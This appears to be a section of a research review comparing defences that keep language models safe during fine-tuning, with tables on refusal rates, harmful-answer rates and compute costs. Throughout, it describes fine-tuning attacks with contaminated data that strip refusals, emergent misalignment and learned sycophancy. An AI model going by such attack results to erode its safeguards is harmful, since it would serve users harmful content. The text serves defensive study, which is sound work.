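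In supervised fine-tuning the correct answers are already in the data, so a model that the vector has made malicious can still learn from them. In reinforcement learning the model has to write the answers itself. The method used here, GRPO, samples several answers to each problem and makes those with above-average rewards more likely. If steering prevents the model from ever solving a problem, there is no correct answer to reinforce. This fits the training curves, in which the reward collapsed after the group added the vector. The figures average three runs of a small model on 100 test problems. Accuracy varied by about ten points between runs, but a drop of more than 50 points is unlikely to be due to chance.

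### A comparison with the opposite ranking

In *Selective Generalization*, Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues (2025) compared seven methods and found that a KL penalty beat mixing in safe examples. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on harmful medical advice and gave each defence about 300 examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers. Like Kaczér's group, they wanted the model to keep giving bad medical advice while staying aligned elsewhere. Mixing in the safe examples didn't prevent broad misalignment unless they were given so much weight that the model became worse at the task. The KL penalty also beat more sophisticated methods, such as a form of gradient surgery.

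The number of safe examples can't explain the disagreement, since 5% of Kaczér's dataset is 270 examples. A more likely reason is that the two groups applied the penalty to different data. Azarbal and colleagues computed it on the safe examples, while Kaczér's group computed it on the bad advice, where it directly opposes what the model learns from that data. Yi and colleagues likewise got good results with SafeGrad by applying the penalty to separate safety prompts.

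The safe answers may also have been poor. In the comments below *Selective Generalization*, one of its authors explained that they came from a dataset of paired responses, where the preferred answer only had to be better than the other one. Some weren't very well aligned. Training on such answers teaches the model their flaws, whereas a KL penalty uses the starting model's predictions as its target. Mixing worked better when the group switched to a more varied safety dataset. The two comparisons therefore don't show that either method is better in general, and a provider with good safe examples might well prefer mixing.

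In another experiment, the group trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model to find greatest common divisors. In some training examples, a user proposed a correct answer and the model confirmed it. Users never proposed a wrong answer, and the model became more likely to confirm false claims, even about capital cities and medicine. It stopped agreeing with wrong divisors only when the group added examples of it correcting users' mistakes about divisors, and not when the added corrections were about capitals.

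Safe LoRA also did badly here. Azarbal's group suspects that the alignment direction Safe LoRA protects captures refusal but not resistance to flattery, and that safety training may even weaken that resistance. The intervals around these results were wide, although the medical results varied little between runs.

### Retesting defences against lost refusals

In their survey of fine-tuning security, Li and colleagues measured how often models refuse harmful requests, which neither of these comparisons did. They tested SaLoRA and Lisa on models of 1 to 4 billion parameters that the methods' developers had not used. For SaLoRA, they fine-tuned two safety-trained models on 5,000 Alpaca examples, with and without 250 harmful examples. The table gives the share of 100 harmful requests that each model refused.

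| | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen3 4B |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 82% | 100% |
| Harmless data, ordinary LoRA | 95% | 99% |
| Harmless data, SaLoRA | 99% | 99% |
| 5% harmful data, ordinary LoRA | 4% | 6% |
| 5% harmful data, SaLoRA | 16% | 12% |

Li's group concludes that SaLoRA suits harmless fine-tuning. The 99% refusal rate is weak evidence for this, because ordinary LoRA did little or no damage on the same data. When 5% of the data was harmful, attacks on the SaLoRA models still succeeded 84% to 88% of the time. This difference between harmless and harmful data may help explain SaLoRA's conflicting results in earlier tests, since Bach and colleagues used harmless data and Zhang and colleagues mostly used contaminated data.

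The survey's test of Lisa used 2,000 examples of sentiment classification, with a tenth of them replaced by harmful ones. Lisa lowered the share of harmful answers from 89% to 78.5% in the Llama model and from 90% to 77.5% in the Qwen model. Li's group also reports that Lisa didn't reduce task accuracy, which was 53% to 55% for all the safety-trained models. Guessing would give about 50%, since the task has only two possible answers, so the models had hardly learned the task and the experiment can't show whether Lisa interferes with learning it.

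Refusal rates before fine-tuning also varied within the survey. The same Llama model refused 82% of the requests in the SaLoRA test and 74% of 50 requests in another experiment. Attack success rates from different tests could differ by several points for this reason alone.

### When "C" counts as unsafe

In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) examined how such numbers come about. They work at Canada's National Research Council and ran the study for the Canadian AI Safety Institute. They fine-tuned four Llama and Qwen models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on five harmless datasets, with four LoRA settings and up to five passes over the data. They then gave the models 1,840 harmful prompts from several benchmarks, and used Llama Guard to classify whether each answer was harmful and the SORRY-Bench benchmark's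 judge to classify whether the model had complied.

Two of the datasets train models to give very short answers. One of them, ARC, contains multiple-choice science questions that are answered with a single letter. After training on it, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model often answered harmful requests with a single letter. Answering "C" to a question about how to build a weapon doesn't help the user build one, but Llama Guard marked many of these answers as unsafe. The model's harmfulness rate rose from 27% before training to 49%, largely because it had lost the ability to hold a conversation.

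Vishnubhotla's group recommends measuring perplexity alongside safety. Perplexity is the exponential of a separate language model's average loss per token on the text, so incoherent answers tend to score high. Another option is to rewrite the harmful prompts as multiple-choice questions, which would test the model in the format its users will see.

Safety results depended on the benchmark, even when the answers were coherent. After training on school maths, the 8-billion-parameter Llama model was safer than the starting model on SORRY-Bench but less safe on a set of clearly harmful prompts from the BeaverTails collection. Results also depended on the judge. As the 1-billion-parameter Llama model trained longer on Alpaca, its answers became less harmful according to Llama Guard, while compliance rose according to the SORRY-Bench judge. Both results could be correct, because a model can comply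 with a request without giving a useful answer.

The choice of test questions matters in a similar way for emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) used the starting model's activations to measure how far each test question was from the bad training data. In all twelve of its settings, closer questions produced more misaligned answers, so a defence tested only on distant questions would have less misalignment to prevent. Dubiński and colleagues found that standard questions can also miss misalignment that appears when a prompt resembles the training data.

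### What remains of Safe LoRA's benefit?

Vishnubhotla and colleagues trained models with ordinary LoRA and with Safe LoRA, then compared the most accurate version from each method, so that a defence would not score well just by preventing the model from learning. The table gives accuracy and the share of harmful answers for the two tasks that require longer answers.

| Task and model | Accuracy: LoRA | Accuracy: Safe LoRA | Harmful: LoRA | Harmful: Safe LoRA |
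|---|---|---|---|---|
| **School maths** | | | | |
| Llama 1B | 35.8% | 32.7% | 11.2% | 7.2% |
| Llama 8B | 68.5% | 67.8% | 6.9% | 3.2% |
| Qwen 4B | 72.8% | 79.1% | 8.5% | 6.9% |
| Qwen 8B | 76.8% | 81.6% | 7.0% | 5.9% |
| **Science questions** | | | | |
| Llama 1B | 55.4% | 47.4% | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Llama 8B | 74.1% | 69.9% | 3.6% | 6.7% |
| Qwen 4B | 75.3% | 76.8% | 14.2% | 8.3% |
| Qwen 8B | 77.7% | 75.9% | 5.7% | 9.7% |

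Safe LoRA made the models safer in six of the eight cases, by 1 to 6 percentage points. In the other two, it made them less safe and less accurate. The clearest success was with the larger Llama model on school maths, where harmful answers fell by more than half and accuracy hardly changed.

Safe LoRA's largest apparent benefit came on a dataset of multiple-choice science questions, where the smaller Qwen model's rate of harmful answers fell from 48.7% to 5.8%. One-letter answers had inflated the 48.7% figure, so much of the drop may reflect a return to full sentences. On a dataset of true-or-false questions, Safe LoRA had no clear safety benefit in any of the four models.

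These gains are modest, but the models had lost little safety in the first place. The study didn't test harmful fine-tuning, which does far more damage than any of these harmless datasets, and it didn't compare Safe LoRA with other defences. Even so, choosing each method's settings by task accuracy is fairer than fixing them in advance, since most customers would choose them that way.

### How much is chance?

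Two training runs can give different results even with the same data, settings and judge. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, measured this with 150 versions of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model and a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. They trained on Dolly and Alpaca and repeated each run with five random seeds, which mainly change the order of the examples and the initial LoRA weights. They then tested the models on the 440 prompts of SORRY-Bench. After four passes over Dolly, two Llama models whose training differed only in the seed complied with 73% and 82% of the harmful requests.

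Part of that gap arises because a model at a temperature above zero picks each token partly at random, so it can respond differently to the same prompt. When a user asked for insults aimed at Asian students, one of Fraser's models scolded the user in one answer and wrote racist abuse in another. The scores of fine-tuned models also varied more between repeated tests than those of the starting models.

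This matters for every result so far that comes from a single run. If a defended model complies with 75% of requests and an undefended one with 80%, the difference could easily come from the seed, whereas GuardSpace's reduction from 56% to under 4% on contaminated data is too large to have come from it. Fraser and colleagues suggest that, with a fixed budget, five runs of one model may be more useful than single runs of five models. Some measurements probably vary less than others, as the medical results from Azarbal's group suggest, but researchers can't know this without repeating the runs.

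Compliance rates also don't measure how harmful the answers are. When asked for insults to use against a mother-in-law, Fraser's Llama model produced a rambling remark about the economy, while the Mistral model wrote a list of real insults. The benchmark counted both as compliance. On a separate toxicity scale from 0 to 1, the first answer scored 0.04 and the second 0.90.

The same group fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini on the two datasets, and the model became less harmful. The training log listed a safety evaluation, and Fraser's group suspects that OpenAI added other safeguards that customers can't see. Outsiders can't tell which safeguard made the model less harmful. Results from open models may therefore overstate the damage that harmless data does inside a commercial service.

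### Towards a common benchmark

A shared benchmark would remove some of these problems. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) is one for open models that people can modify freely. It tested nine attacks on 21 models, most with 8 billion parameters or fewer, and searched 40 configurations of each attack for the most damaging one. An attack counted only if the model kept at least 90% of its original score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. Without that condition, the search could pick models that agree to everything but have lost their abilities, as happened with one Qwen model whose MMLU-Pro score fell from 59% to 18%.

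The group's main safety measure was StrongREJECT, which scores whether the model complied and how specific and convincing its harmful answer was. Attacks that raised this score usually raised scores on three other safety benchmarks too, with correlations of 0.54 to 0.71. At that level of correlation, the benchmarks give broadly similar results for which attacks do serious damage, but two defences with similar StrongREJECT scores could easily rank in the opposite order on another benchmark.

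Attack strength can matter even more, so results from a weak attack alone can be misleading. When the attacker could take at most 64 training steps on data that was 2% harmful, a well-tuned version of Booster, a method that hardens a model before release, cut the StrongREJECT score of an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model from 0.56 to 0.07, on a scale from 0 to 1. Under the full-strength attack, the score was at least 0.82 in every configuration tested.

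*TamperBench* evaluates defences that developers build into a model before release, such as Booster. It leaves out defences that act during or after fine-tuning, because nobody can enforce them once the weights are public. There is still no shared test of data filters, training penalties and steering in which someone other than their developers tunes each defence and each attack with equal care.

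## Is one intervention point enough?

In small open models, combining two defences has usually kept a model safer than using either one alone. But the second defence tends to add less protection than it provides by itself, and in some models it partly reverses the first one's effect. There is also a theoretical argument that a defender must constrain both weights and activations, but it has a serious gap.

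### The argument for constraining both

Songping Peng and colleagues make this argument in *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models*. Take a single layer that receives an input vector h, multiplies it by a weight matrix W and applies a function f to each number in the result. Its output is y = f(Wh). Let W₀ and h₀ be the weights and input in the starting model, and let ΔW and Δh be the changes that fine-tuning makes to them. If both changes are small, the output changes by approximately

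$$\Delta y \approx f'(W_0 h_0) \odot \big(W_0\,\Delta h + \Delta W\, h_0\big).$$

Here f′ is the slope of f, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors element by element. The term W₀Δh is the effect of the change in input under the old weights, and ΔWh₀ is the effect of the change in weights on the old input.

Suppose f leaves numbers unchanged, the weight rises from 2 to 2.2, and the input rises from 1 to 1.3. The output then rises from 2 to 2.86. The changed input accounts for 0.6 of the increase and the changed weight for 0.2. The remaining 0.06 comes from the product ΔWΔh, which the approximation leaves out.

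Peng and colleagues then remove one term at a time. If a defence holds ΔW near zero, the output can still move because the input has moved. If it holds Δh near zero, the output can still move because the weights have. They also derive an upper bound,

$$\lVert\Delta y\rVert \le s\,\big(\lVert W_0\rVert\,\lVert\Delta h\rVert + \lVert\Delta W\rVert\,\lVert h_0\rVert\big),$$

where s is the largest slope in f′(W₀h₀), and conclude that neither constraint is sufficient alone.

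### Does the argument hold?

The formula treats Δh and ΔW as separate causes, but a layer's input is the output of the layers below it. Given the same prompt, the first layer receives the same input in the starting model and the adapted model. If no layer's weights have changed, the first layer's output is the same in both models, and so is the output of every layer after it. Activations therefore can't drift unless some weights have changed, so the case against weight constraints applies only to constraints that leave out some layers or hold only approximately.

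Most practical weight constraints have such gaps. SPPFT, for example, leaves the layers below its frozen band trainable. Small errors can also build up across layers. A 1% change that grew by a tenth at every layer would reach about 21% after 32 layers. But a defender could deal with these gaps by constraining the weights more completely, without adding an activation constraint.

The upper bound only limits how far the output can move, so it doesn't show that harm follows either. The actual movement may be much smaller. If the changed input added 0.6 to the output and the changed weight subtracted 0.6, the output would stay the same. Movement also isn't always harmful. Lu and colleagues found that learning a harmless task moved activations further than restricted harmful training did. Their defence constrains only the final activation on a few harmful prompts, yet it prevented most of the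 damage, which is a counterexample to the claim that one constraint is never enough.

The case against activation constraints is stronger, because a defender can enforce them only on the prompts that the training program runs. As in the GuardSpace example, an update can change nothing on the sampled prompts and still change the output on an unseen one. Constraining the sampled prompts in Lu's method evidently preserved safety on many others too, but there is no mathematical guarantee that it will do so for every harmful request.

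Another experiment by Lu and colleagues supports Peng's conclusion about weights. They trained a rank-1 LoRA adapter on harmful data with one of its two vectors random and frozen, which confined the update to a tiny random part of weight space. The model became harmful in every trial, so blocking a few known harmful directions is unlikely to work. The result is less relevant to a projection that cancels an update's effect on harmful prompts, since a random update generally affects those prompts.

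### Projecting weights and penalising features

Peng's group combines the two kinds of constraint in Coupled Weight and Activation Constraints (CWAC). The weight constraint is a projection much like GuardSpace's. It applies to one matrix in each middle layer, the output matrix of the feed-forward block (the part that processes each token separately), through which the block writes to the residual stream.

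To build it, the researchers collect the matrix's inputs on refused harmful prompts as the columns of X and take the eigenvectors of XXᵀ with eigenvalues below a small threshold. If these eigenvectors are the columns of U, the projection Π leaves the output on those inputs almost unchanged:

$$\Pi = UU^\top, \qquad (W_0 + \Delta W\,\Pi)\,X \approx W_0 X.$$

For the activation constraint, the group trains a sparse autoencoder on about 100 million tokens, 70% of them from harmful prompts that the model refuses. The group picks the 100 features most relevant to safety and records their values on harmful prompts in the starting model. During fine-tuning, the program runs B harmful prompts alongside each batch of task data and minimises

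$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \frac{\lambda}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\lVert z_b - z_b^{0}\rVert^2,$$

where z_b holds the current feature values for prompt b, z_b⁰ holds the recorded ones, and λ is 0.5. With one prompt, a feature that fell from 3 to 1 would add 2 to the loss. All the other features can change freely, which should leave more room to learn than LDIFS does.

CWAC doesn't minimise the upper bound. The projection restricts the direction of an update but not its size, most of the weight matrices have no projection, and the penalty covers only 100 features. Both constraints also depend on sampled harmful prompts, so neither might cover a request unlike those prompts. Updates may also move back into the protected directions, because the published algorithm projects the gradients but the AdamW optimiser used in the experiments then rescales each weight's step separately.

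### How well did CWAC work?

Peng and colleagues fully fine-tuned four open models on 5,000 harmless examples from each of three tasks: classifying the sentiment of film reviews, sorting news by topic and solving school maths problems. The table shows the average share of harmful answers, except in the last column, which shows Llama-2's average task accuracy. SafeInstr is the mixing method from Bianchi's group.

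| Method | Llama-2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Gemma 2 9B | Accuracy, Llama-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 52.5% | 66.0% | 64.5% | 42.2% | 85.0% |
| Lisa | 28.4% | 38.1% | 48.8% | 26.6% | 70.0% |
| SafeInstr | 19.4% | 23.4% | 34.3% | 25.4% | 65.5% |
| SPPFT | 24.5% | 20.2% | 36.8% | 19.7% | 70.3% |
| AsFT | 18.9% | 17.6% | 33.7% | 29.5% | 78.1% |
| CWAC | 10.8% | 9.8% | 24.2% | 10.1% | 85.1% |

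CWAC had the lowest average for every model and didn't reduce Llama-2's accuracy. The comparison leaves out GuardSpace, the method most similar to CWAC's weight constraint.

Some of the other figures are surprising. After ordinary fine-tuning on maths, Llama-2 solved 71% of the problems and gave harmful answers 52% of the time. In the GuardSpace comparison, the figures for ordinary LoRA were about 25% and 9%. The first model was fully fine-tuned on five times as many examples, which may explain part of the difference. CWAC also raised Mistral's accuracy on medical questions from 64.5% to 90.7%, which is harder to explain because a constraint on training shouldn't normally make a model so much better at the task. The baselines may have had poor settings.

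The protection weakened as the share of harmful data grew. For Llama-2 on the sentiment task, the rate of harmful answers with CWAC rose from 10.5% when 5% of the data was harmful to 30.8% when half was. The rate rose from 38.5% to 45.8% with AsFT, and from 72.7% to 82.0% with ordinary fine-tuning.

High learning rates did more damage. In a separate test, CWAC's harmfulness rate rose from 35% at low learning rates to 68% at high ones, while that of ordinary fine-tuning rose from 53% to 80%. A model trained with CWAC at a high learning rate was less safe than one trained with no defence at a low learning rate. CWAC's lowest harmfulness rate in this test was still about three times its average in the main comparison, so the two experiments probably used different conditions.

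### Do the two constraints add up?

Peng's group also tested each constraint alone. If the two worked independently, the share of harmful answers remaining under both would equal the share remaining under one multiplied by the share remaining under the other. In Llama-2, the weight constraint left 36% of the harmful answers and the activation constraint left 39%, so together they would leave 14%, reducing the rate of harmful answers from the original 50.2% to 7.0%. The last column of the table gives this calculation for each model. It is only a rough guide, because the starting models may give some harmful answers too.

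| Model | Neither | Weights only | Activations only | Both | Both, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 50.2% | 17.8% | 19.6% | 12.8% | 7.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 52.2% | 17.1% | 19.0% | 10.9% | 6.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 64.8% | 19.3% | 31.9% | 23.8% | 9.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 48.7% | 17.0% | 20.0% | 10.1% | 7.0% |

Combining the constraints worked better than using either alone in three models, but the gain was smaller than it would have been if the two worked independently. They apparently prevent many of the same harmful answers, which makes sense when both protect the model's response to similar prompts. The gain in Llama-2 may be smaller than the paper's averages suggest. The paper reports an average of 17.8% for the weight constraint, but the three task scores listed beside it average 14.5%. If those scores are right, adding the activation constraint improved the average by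 less than two points.

On all three tasks, Mistral was safer with the weight constraint alone than with the combination. The activation constraint was much weaker in Mistral than in the other models, so the sparse autoencoder may have picked out poor features. Holding the wrong features fixed could force the weights to change in ways that hurt safety. The tables don't show variation between runs, so chance may also have contributed.

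### Choosing safety data unlike the later task

Defences can also be combined across stages of a model's lifecycle. In their survey of fine-tuning security, Li and colleagues report that defences designed for one stage rarely stopped attacks from another, and they list combining defences across stages as an open problem.

*Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* tested one such pairing, between the original safety data and a defence used during fine-tuning. The researchers did the safety training themselves, starting from the pretrained Llama-2 7B. They selected 5,000 refusal examples from a pool of about 7,700, taking either those whose final activations were most similar to those of the later task's data or those whose activations were least similar.

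They then fine-tuned each model on Alpaca or on SAMSum, a set of chat summaries. Some runs also used SafeInstr or BEA. BEA adds safety examples that begin with a secret trigger phrase and inserts the same phrase when the model is in use. The table gives the share of harmful answers.

| Task and defence | Similar safety data | Dissimilar safety data | All 7,700 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca, none | 44.7% | 39.7% | 32.3% |
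| Alpaca, SafeInstr | 27.7% | 17.3% | 21.7% |
| Alpaca, BEA | 14.7% | 5.7% | 3.7% |
| SAMSum, none | 39.0% | 35.7% | 29.7% |
| SAMSum, SafeInstr | 4.3% | 2.0% | 2.7% |
| SAMSum, BEA | 6.0% | 2.3% | 2.0% |

Dissimilar data was safer in every row, and on Alpaca its advantage grew from 5 points to about 10 with SafeInstr, so the gains from the two methods didn't simply overlap. However, the percentages are consistent with a 300-prompt test, where a 5-point difference could easily be chance.

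Using all the safety data beat using only the dissimilar subset in four of the six rows, so a provider would usually do better to keep all of it. A provider also rarely knows a customer's task when it does the safety training. The paper suggests instead choosing, from several finished models, the one whose safety data least resembles the customer's data.

### Hardening a model before fine-tuning

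Vaccine is a defence that acts during the original safety training. At each step it finds the small change in the activations that would most increase the loss on refusals, adds that change, and trains the model to refuse anyway. *Lisa* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) introduces a defence of the same name that acts later, during fine-tuning, and combines it with Vaccine and also with a filter that removes harmful examples. During safety training, *Booster* simulates a harmful training step and trains the model so that such steps make less progress. The table shows how often Llama-2 7B gave harmful answers, averaged over different shares of harmful data in the first two rows and over different dataset sizes in the third.

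| Pair | Neither | First only | Second only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine and Lisa | 48.3% | 46.9% | 39.6% | 32.9% |
| Data filter and Lisa | 45.9% | 39.1% | 39.9% | 34.2% |
| Vaccine and Booster | not given | 62.1% | 45.1% | 41.2% |

Vaccine alone gained 1.4 points and Lisa alone 8.7, but together they gained 15.4. This is probably because Vaccine protects the model only when fine-tuning is fairly mild. With 1,000 fine-tuning examples, Vaccine cut harmful answers from 44.7% to 34.6%, but with 5,000 it did no better than ordinary training. Lisa limits how far the weights move, which may keep the model within the range where Vaccine works. On entirely harmless data, the pair did no better than Vaccine alone.

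The filter alone gained 6.8 points, Lisa alone gained 6.0, and the two together gained 11.7, so their effects nearly added up. This makes sense because Lisa can counteract harmful examples that the filter misses. In the Vaccine experiments, a model fine-tuned in the ordinary way on harmless data gave 34.6% harmful answers, so the filter and Lisa together may have removed nearly all the damage from contamination.

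The benefits of Vaccine and Booster overlapped more. According to *Booster* (2024), adding Vaccine improved on Booster alone by only 3.9 points. *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (Akram, Yenugu and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar combination, which scored best on OpenAI's moderation model but refused only 20% of harmful requests, compared with 50% for Booster alone. The test used just ten requests, and a second run of the same combination refused 40%, so the apparent conflict may well be due to chance.

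### When one defence undoes another

A provider may also change a model later for reasons unrelated to fine-tuning attacks, such as removing private data or reducing stereotypes. In *Defenses at Odds*, Meng, Chen and colleagues (2026) applied pairs of safety, privacy and fairness defences in sequence to six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. In 57 of 144 ordered pairs, the second defence achieved its own aim but weakened the first.

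That count includes tiny losses. In the 48 pairs where safety training came first, the second defence made the model safer still in 30 and less safe in 18. In ten of those 18, the model lost more than a tenth of the safety it had gained from the safety training. Each pair had only one training run, so the smaller changes may not be repeatable.

The same pair of defences could also have opposite effects in different models. Removing private data undid about 70% of the gain from safety training in a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, but cut attack success from 26.7% to 14.4% in a 7-billion-parameter one. The order of the defences also mattered, so testing them in one order doesn't show how they will work in the other.

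Meng and colleagues traced some of the conflicts to the second defence reversing activation shifts that the first relied on. They penalised such reversals while training the second defence. In six pairs of defences chosen because they conflicted, this preserved more of the first defence's benefit, and the second still worked.

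## What does each intervention cost?

In small open models, most defences add less than a third to the computation of fine-tuning, and several add almost nothing. Finding the right strength for a defence can take far more computation, because each strength tried requires another training run. Some methods also need access to weights or activations that customers of a closed model don't have.

A provider does some of the work once for each starting model, some for every fine-tuning job, and some for every answer. The table lists these separately, along with the access and choices each method requires. A GPU-hour is one graphics processor running for an hour.

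| Method | Paid once | Added to each job | Added to each answer | Access needed | Settings to choose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient filter (SimpleLoRIF) | Gradients of 43,469 unsafe answers | Scoring every example, less the training saved | None | Data, weights of a small scoring model | Share to remove |
| Selected safe examples (Interleaving++) | Misaligned models, scoring of candidates | 5% more training | None | Data, starting weights | Share to add |
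| Inoculation prompt | None | A few tokens per example | None | Training prompts | Wording |
| Pure Tuning, Safe Testing | None | None | A safety prompt | Prompts | Wording |
| KL penalty | None | One more forward pass per step | None | Starting weights | Strength |
| Lisa | Safety examples | About 15% in one test | None | Weights | Strength, length of phases |
| Safe LoRA | Alignment direction | One projection | None | Starting and pretrained weights | Threshold |
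| Freezing (SPPFT) | Search for the layers | Slightly less computation | None | Weights | Which layers |
| CWAC | About 7 GPU-hours | 5–10% | None | Weights, activations | Strength, features, threshold |
| Preventative steering | Under 1 GPU-hour per vector | Almost none | None | Activations in training | Trait, layer, strength |
| Steering while answering | Under 1 GPU-hour per vector | None | One addition per steered layer | Activations in use | Trait, layer, strength |

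Few methods add much computation when the model answers. Steering does perhaps 4,096 additions at each chosen layer, while an 8-billion-parameter model does about 8 billion multiplications for every token. HyperSafe adds more computation because it runs a small side network on every prompt.

### Preparation and scoring

Kaczér and colleagues needed less than one GPU-hour to extract a persona vector. CWAC takes longer to prepare because of its sparse autoencoder. According to *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models*, training the autoencoder on about 100 million tokens took 6.5 hours on one processor, and computing the weight projection took another 18 minutes. A provider can reuse these results for every customer but has to recompute them for each new starting model.

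A data filter, by contrast, has to run again for each customer, because each brings new examples. Reddy and colleagues scored the 939,343 examples of Tulu 3 in 61 minutes on eight H100 processors, or about 8 GPU-hours. They saved computation by using a small model and computing gradients only in its last four blocks. The text still has to run forward through the whole network, but the backward pass, which normally takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass, can stop after those four. This gave a 92% speedup, presumably meaning nearly twice as many examples per hour. Using only two blocks made the scores noticeably worse, and using six or eight improved them little.

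In their survey of fine-tuning security, Li and colleagues say that SEAL's data selector saves work because it can be reused across models of different sizes. But SEAL learns a weight for each example in a particular dataset, so this helps only when several models train on the same data.

### How much does the KL penalty add?

The KL penalty needs an extra forward pass at every step to get the starting model's predictions, though Kaczér and colleagues call its training overhead negligible. LDIFS also needs an extra forward pass, to get the starting model's activations.

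In full fine-tuning, each weight matrix takes part in three multiplications that require about equal compute. The first computes the layer's output, the second passes the gradient to the layer below, and the third computes the gradient of the matrix's weights. LoRA almost eliminates the third. By this count, an extra forward pass adds one multiplication to LoRA's two, increasing compute by 50%.

The real figure is probably lower, because LoRA's small matrices slow down training in ways the count doesn't include. *LoRA Is Slower Than You Think* (Ko, 2025) timed three models of 0.3 to 1.5 billion parameters. In the largest, a forward pass without the adapter took 62 milliseconds, while the forward and backward passes of a LoRA step took 222. An extra forward pass would add 28% to the time of that step, and 26% to 31% across all the models and text lengths. Kaczér's group assumes elsewhere in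 its paper that training takes nine times as much compute as a forward pass, which would make the extra pass 11%.

The penalty also takes memory. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the training program must hold two sets of predictions over the whole vocabulary, even with LoRA. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens and four answers of 2,000 tokens each, one set contains 1.2 billion numbers and takes up 2.4 gigabytes at two bytes per number.

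A less efficient design can use much more memory or time. In *Gradient Surgery for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2025), Yi and colleagues measured memory multiplied by time. Ordinary fine-tuning used 7.3 gigabyte-hours, SafeGrad with written refusals used 14.4, and SafeGrad with a KL penalty used 27.7. They attribute the last increase mainly to a separate copy of the starting model. Because they trained with LoRA, they could have avoided the copy by switching the adapter off. SafeGrad applies the penalty to a fixed set of safety prompts, so a provider could also compute the starting model's predictions once and reuse them in every job.

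Measured overheads depend heavily on the implementation. Lisa used 18.3 gigabyte-hours in the same test, 2.5 times as much as ordinary fine-tuning. *Q-realign* (2026) reports that Lisa added 15% to the training time of a 7-billion-parameter model and 3% to its memory use. The two tests used different models and may also have differed in how Lisa's safety steps were counted.

### Does freezing save computation?

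The abstract of *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models* lists lower computation as an advantage of SPPFT over full fine-tuning, but the saving is probably small. As Lee and colleagues describe it, SPPFT freezes a band of interior layers, so the gradient must still pass through them to reach the trainable layers below. Each frozen layer saves one multiplication out of three. Freezing 7 of Llama 3's 32 layers would save 7 of 96 multiplications, or about 7%, in full fine-tuning and almost nothing with LoRA.

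Freezing from the bottom up saves more computation, because the backward pass can stop at the lowest trainable layer. By this count, freezing the 18 lower layers that Lee and colleagues froze in Llama 3.1 saves 36 out of 96, or 38%, in full fine-tuning.

Ko tested this kind of freezing on a 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 model as a way to save time. The method, PaCA, trains selected columns of each weight matrix instead of adding an adapter.

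| Layers trained | Training time | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 45.9% |
| All | 6 h 4 min | 52.0% |
| Upper three quarters | 5 h 16 min | 52.0% |
| Upper half | 4 h 19 min | 47.1% |

Freezing a quarter of the layers cut training time by 13% and didn't affect the score. Freezing half cut it by 29%, but the model lost most of what it had gained from training. The 18 lower layers of Llama 3.1 make up more than half of the network, so freezing them might save time but leave a customer with a less useful model.

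### A provider with 1,000 jobs

Suppose a provider runs 1,000 fine-tuning jobs on a 7-billion-parameter model, each with one pass over 10,000 examples. Kaczér's group estimates that 100 jobs of 6,000 examples take about 80 GPU-hours on an A100. At that speed, each of the provider's jobs takes 1.33 GPU-hours, and all 1,000 take 1,333.

Adding 5% safe examples means 500 more examples per job, or 500,000 in total. That takes about 67 GPU-hours, and each new job requires more.

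Choosing those examples well is a one-time cost. With Interleaving++, K misaligned models and one aligned model each score a pool of candidates. If training on an example costs R times as much as a forward pass, the scoring adds the following fraction to the total cost of training:

$$\frac{(K+1)\,n_{\text{pool}}}{R\,n_{\text{job}}\,n_{\text{runs}}} = \frac{4 \times 10{,}000}{9 \times 10{,}000 \times 1{,}000} \approx 0.04\%$$

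Here K is 3, R is 9, and the pool and each job contain 10,000 examples. (The paper's printed formula swaps the pool and job sizes, which doesn't fit its worked example.) Kaczér's group estimates that scoring such a pool takes about 0.7 GPU-hours. That excludes training the three misaligned models, which would take about 2.4 more GPU-hours at 6,000 examples each. Spread over 1,000 jobs, scoring and training together take about 11 GPU-seconds per job.

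The next table applies the reported overheads of several defences to the same provider. The measurements come from different models and processors, so only large differences are meaningful.

| Defence | Paid once (GPU-hours) | Recurring, 1,000 jobs (GPU-hours) |
|---|---|---|
| Preventative steering | Under 1 | Close to 0 |
| 5% selected safe examples | 3 | 67 |
| CWAC | 7 | 60–130 |
| Gradient filter, removing 20% | Under 1 | 87 for scoring, but 267 saved in training |
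| KL penalty | 0 | 150–410 |
| Lisa | Not reported | 200 |
| Q-realign | Close to 0 | 1,400 |

The KL penalty requires roughly two to six times as much extra computation as the added examples, even though Kaczér's group describes only the penalty's overhead as negligible. The filter saves at least as much computation as it uses, because the model trains on less data. GradShield would require more computation than this filter for any job that fails its safety test, because the provider then has to train the model again.

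Q-realign repairs a fine-tuned model while quantising it, which means storing its numbers less precisely to save memory. The repair took 1.4 GPU-hours for a 7-billion-parameter model, regardless of how long fine-tuning had lasted. In the original test, fine-tuning took 14.5 GPU-hours, so the repair added about a tenth. It would double the bill for this provider's short jobs, but a provider that already planned to quantise its models would incur part of that cost anyway. The repair needs 7 gigabytes of memory, compared with 28 for LoRA training, so it can run on cheaper hardware.

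### Who has the necessary access?

A customer of a closed fine-tuning service can usually change only the data. They can still add safe examples and, if the service accepts custom system prompts, use inoculation or Pure Tuning, Safe Testing. They may also be able to use gradient filtering, since scores from the small Qwen model also helped Llama and Olmo models.

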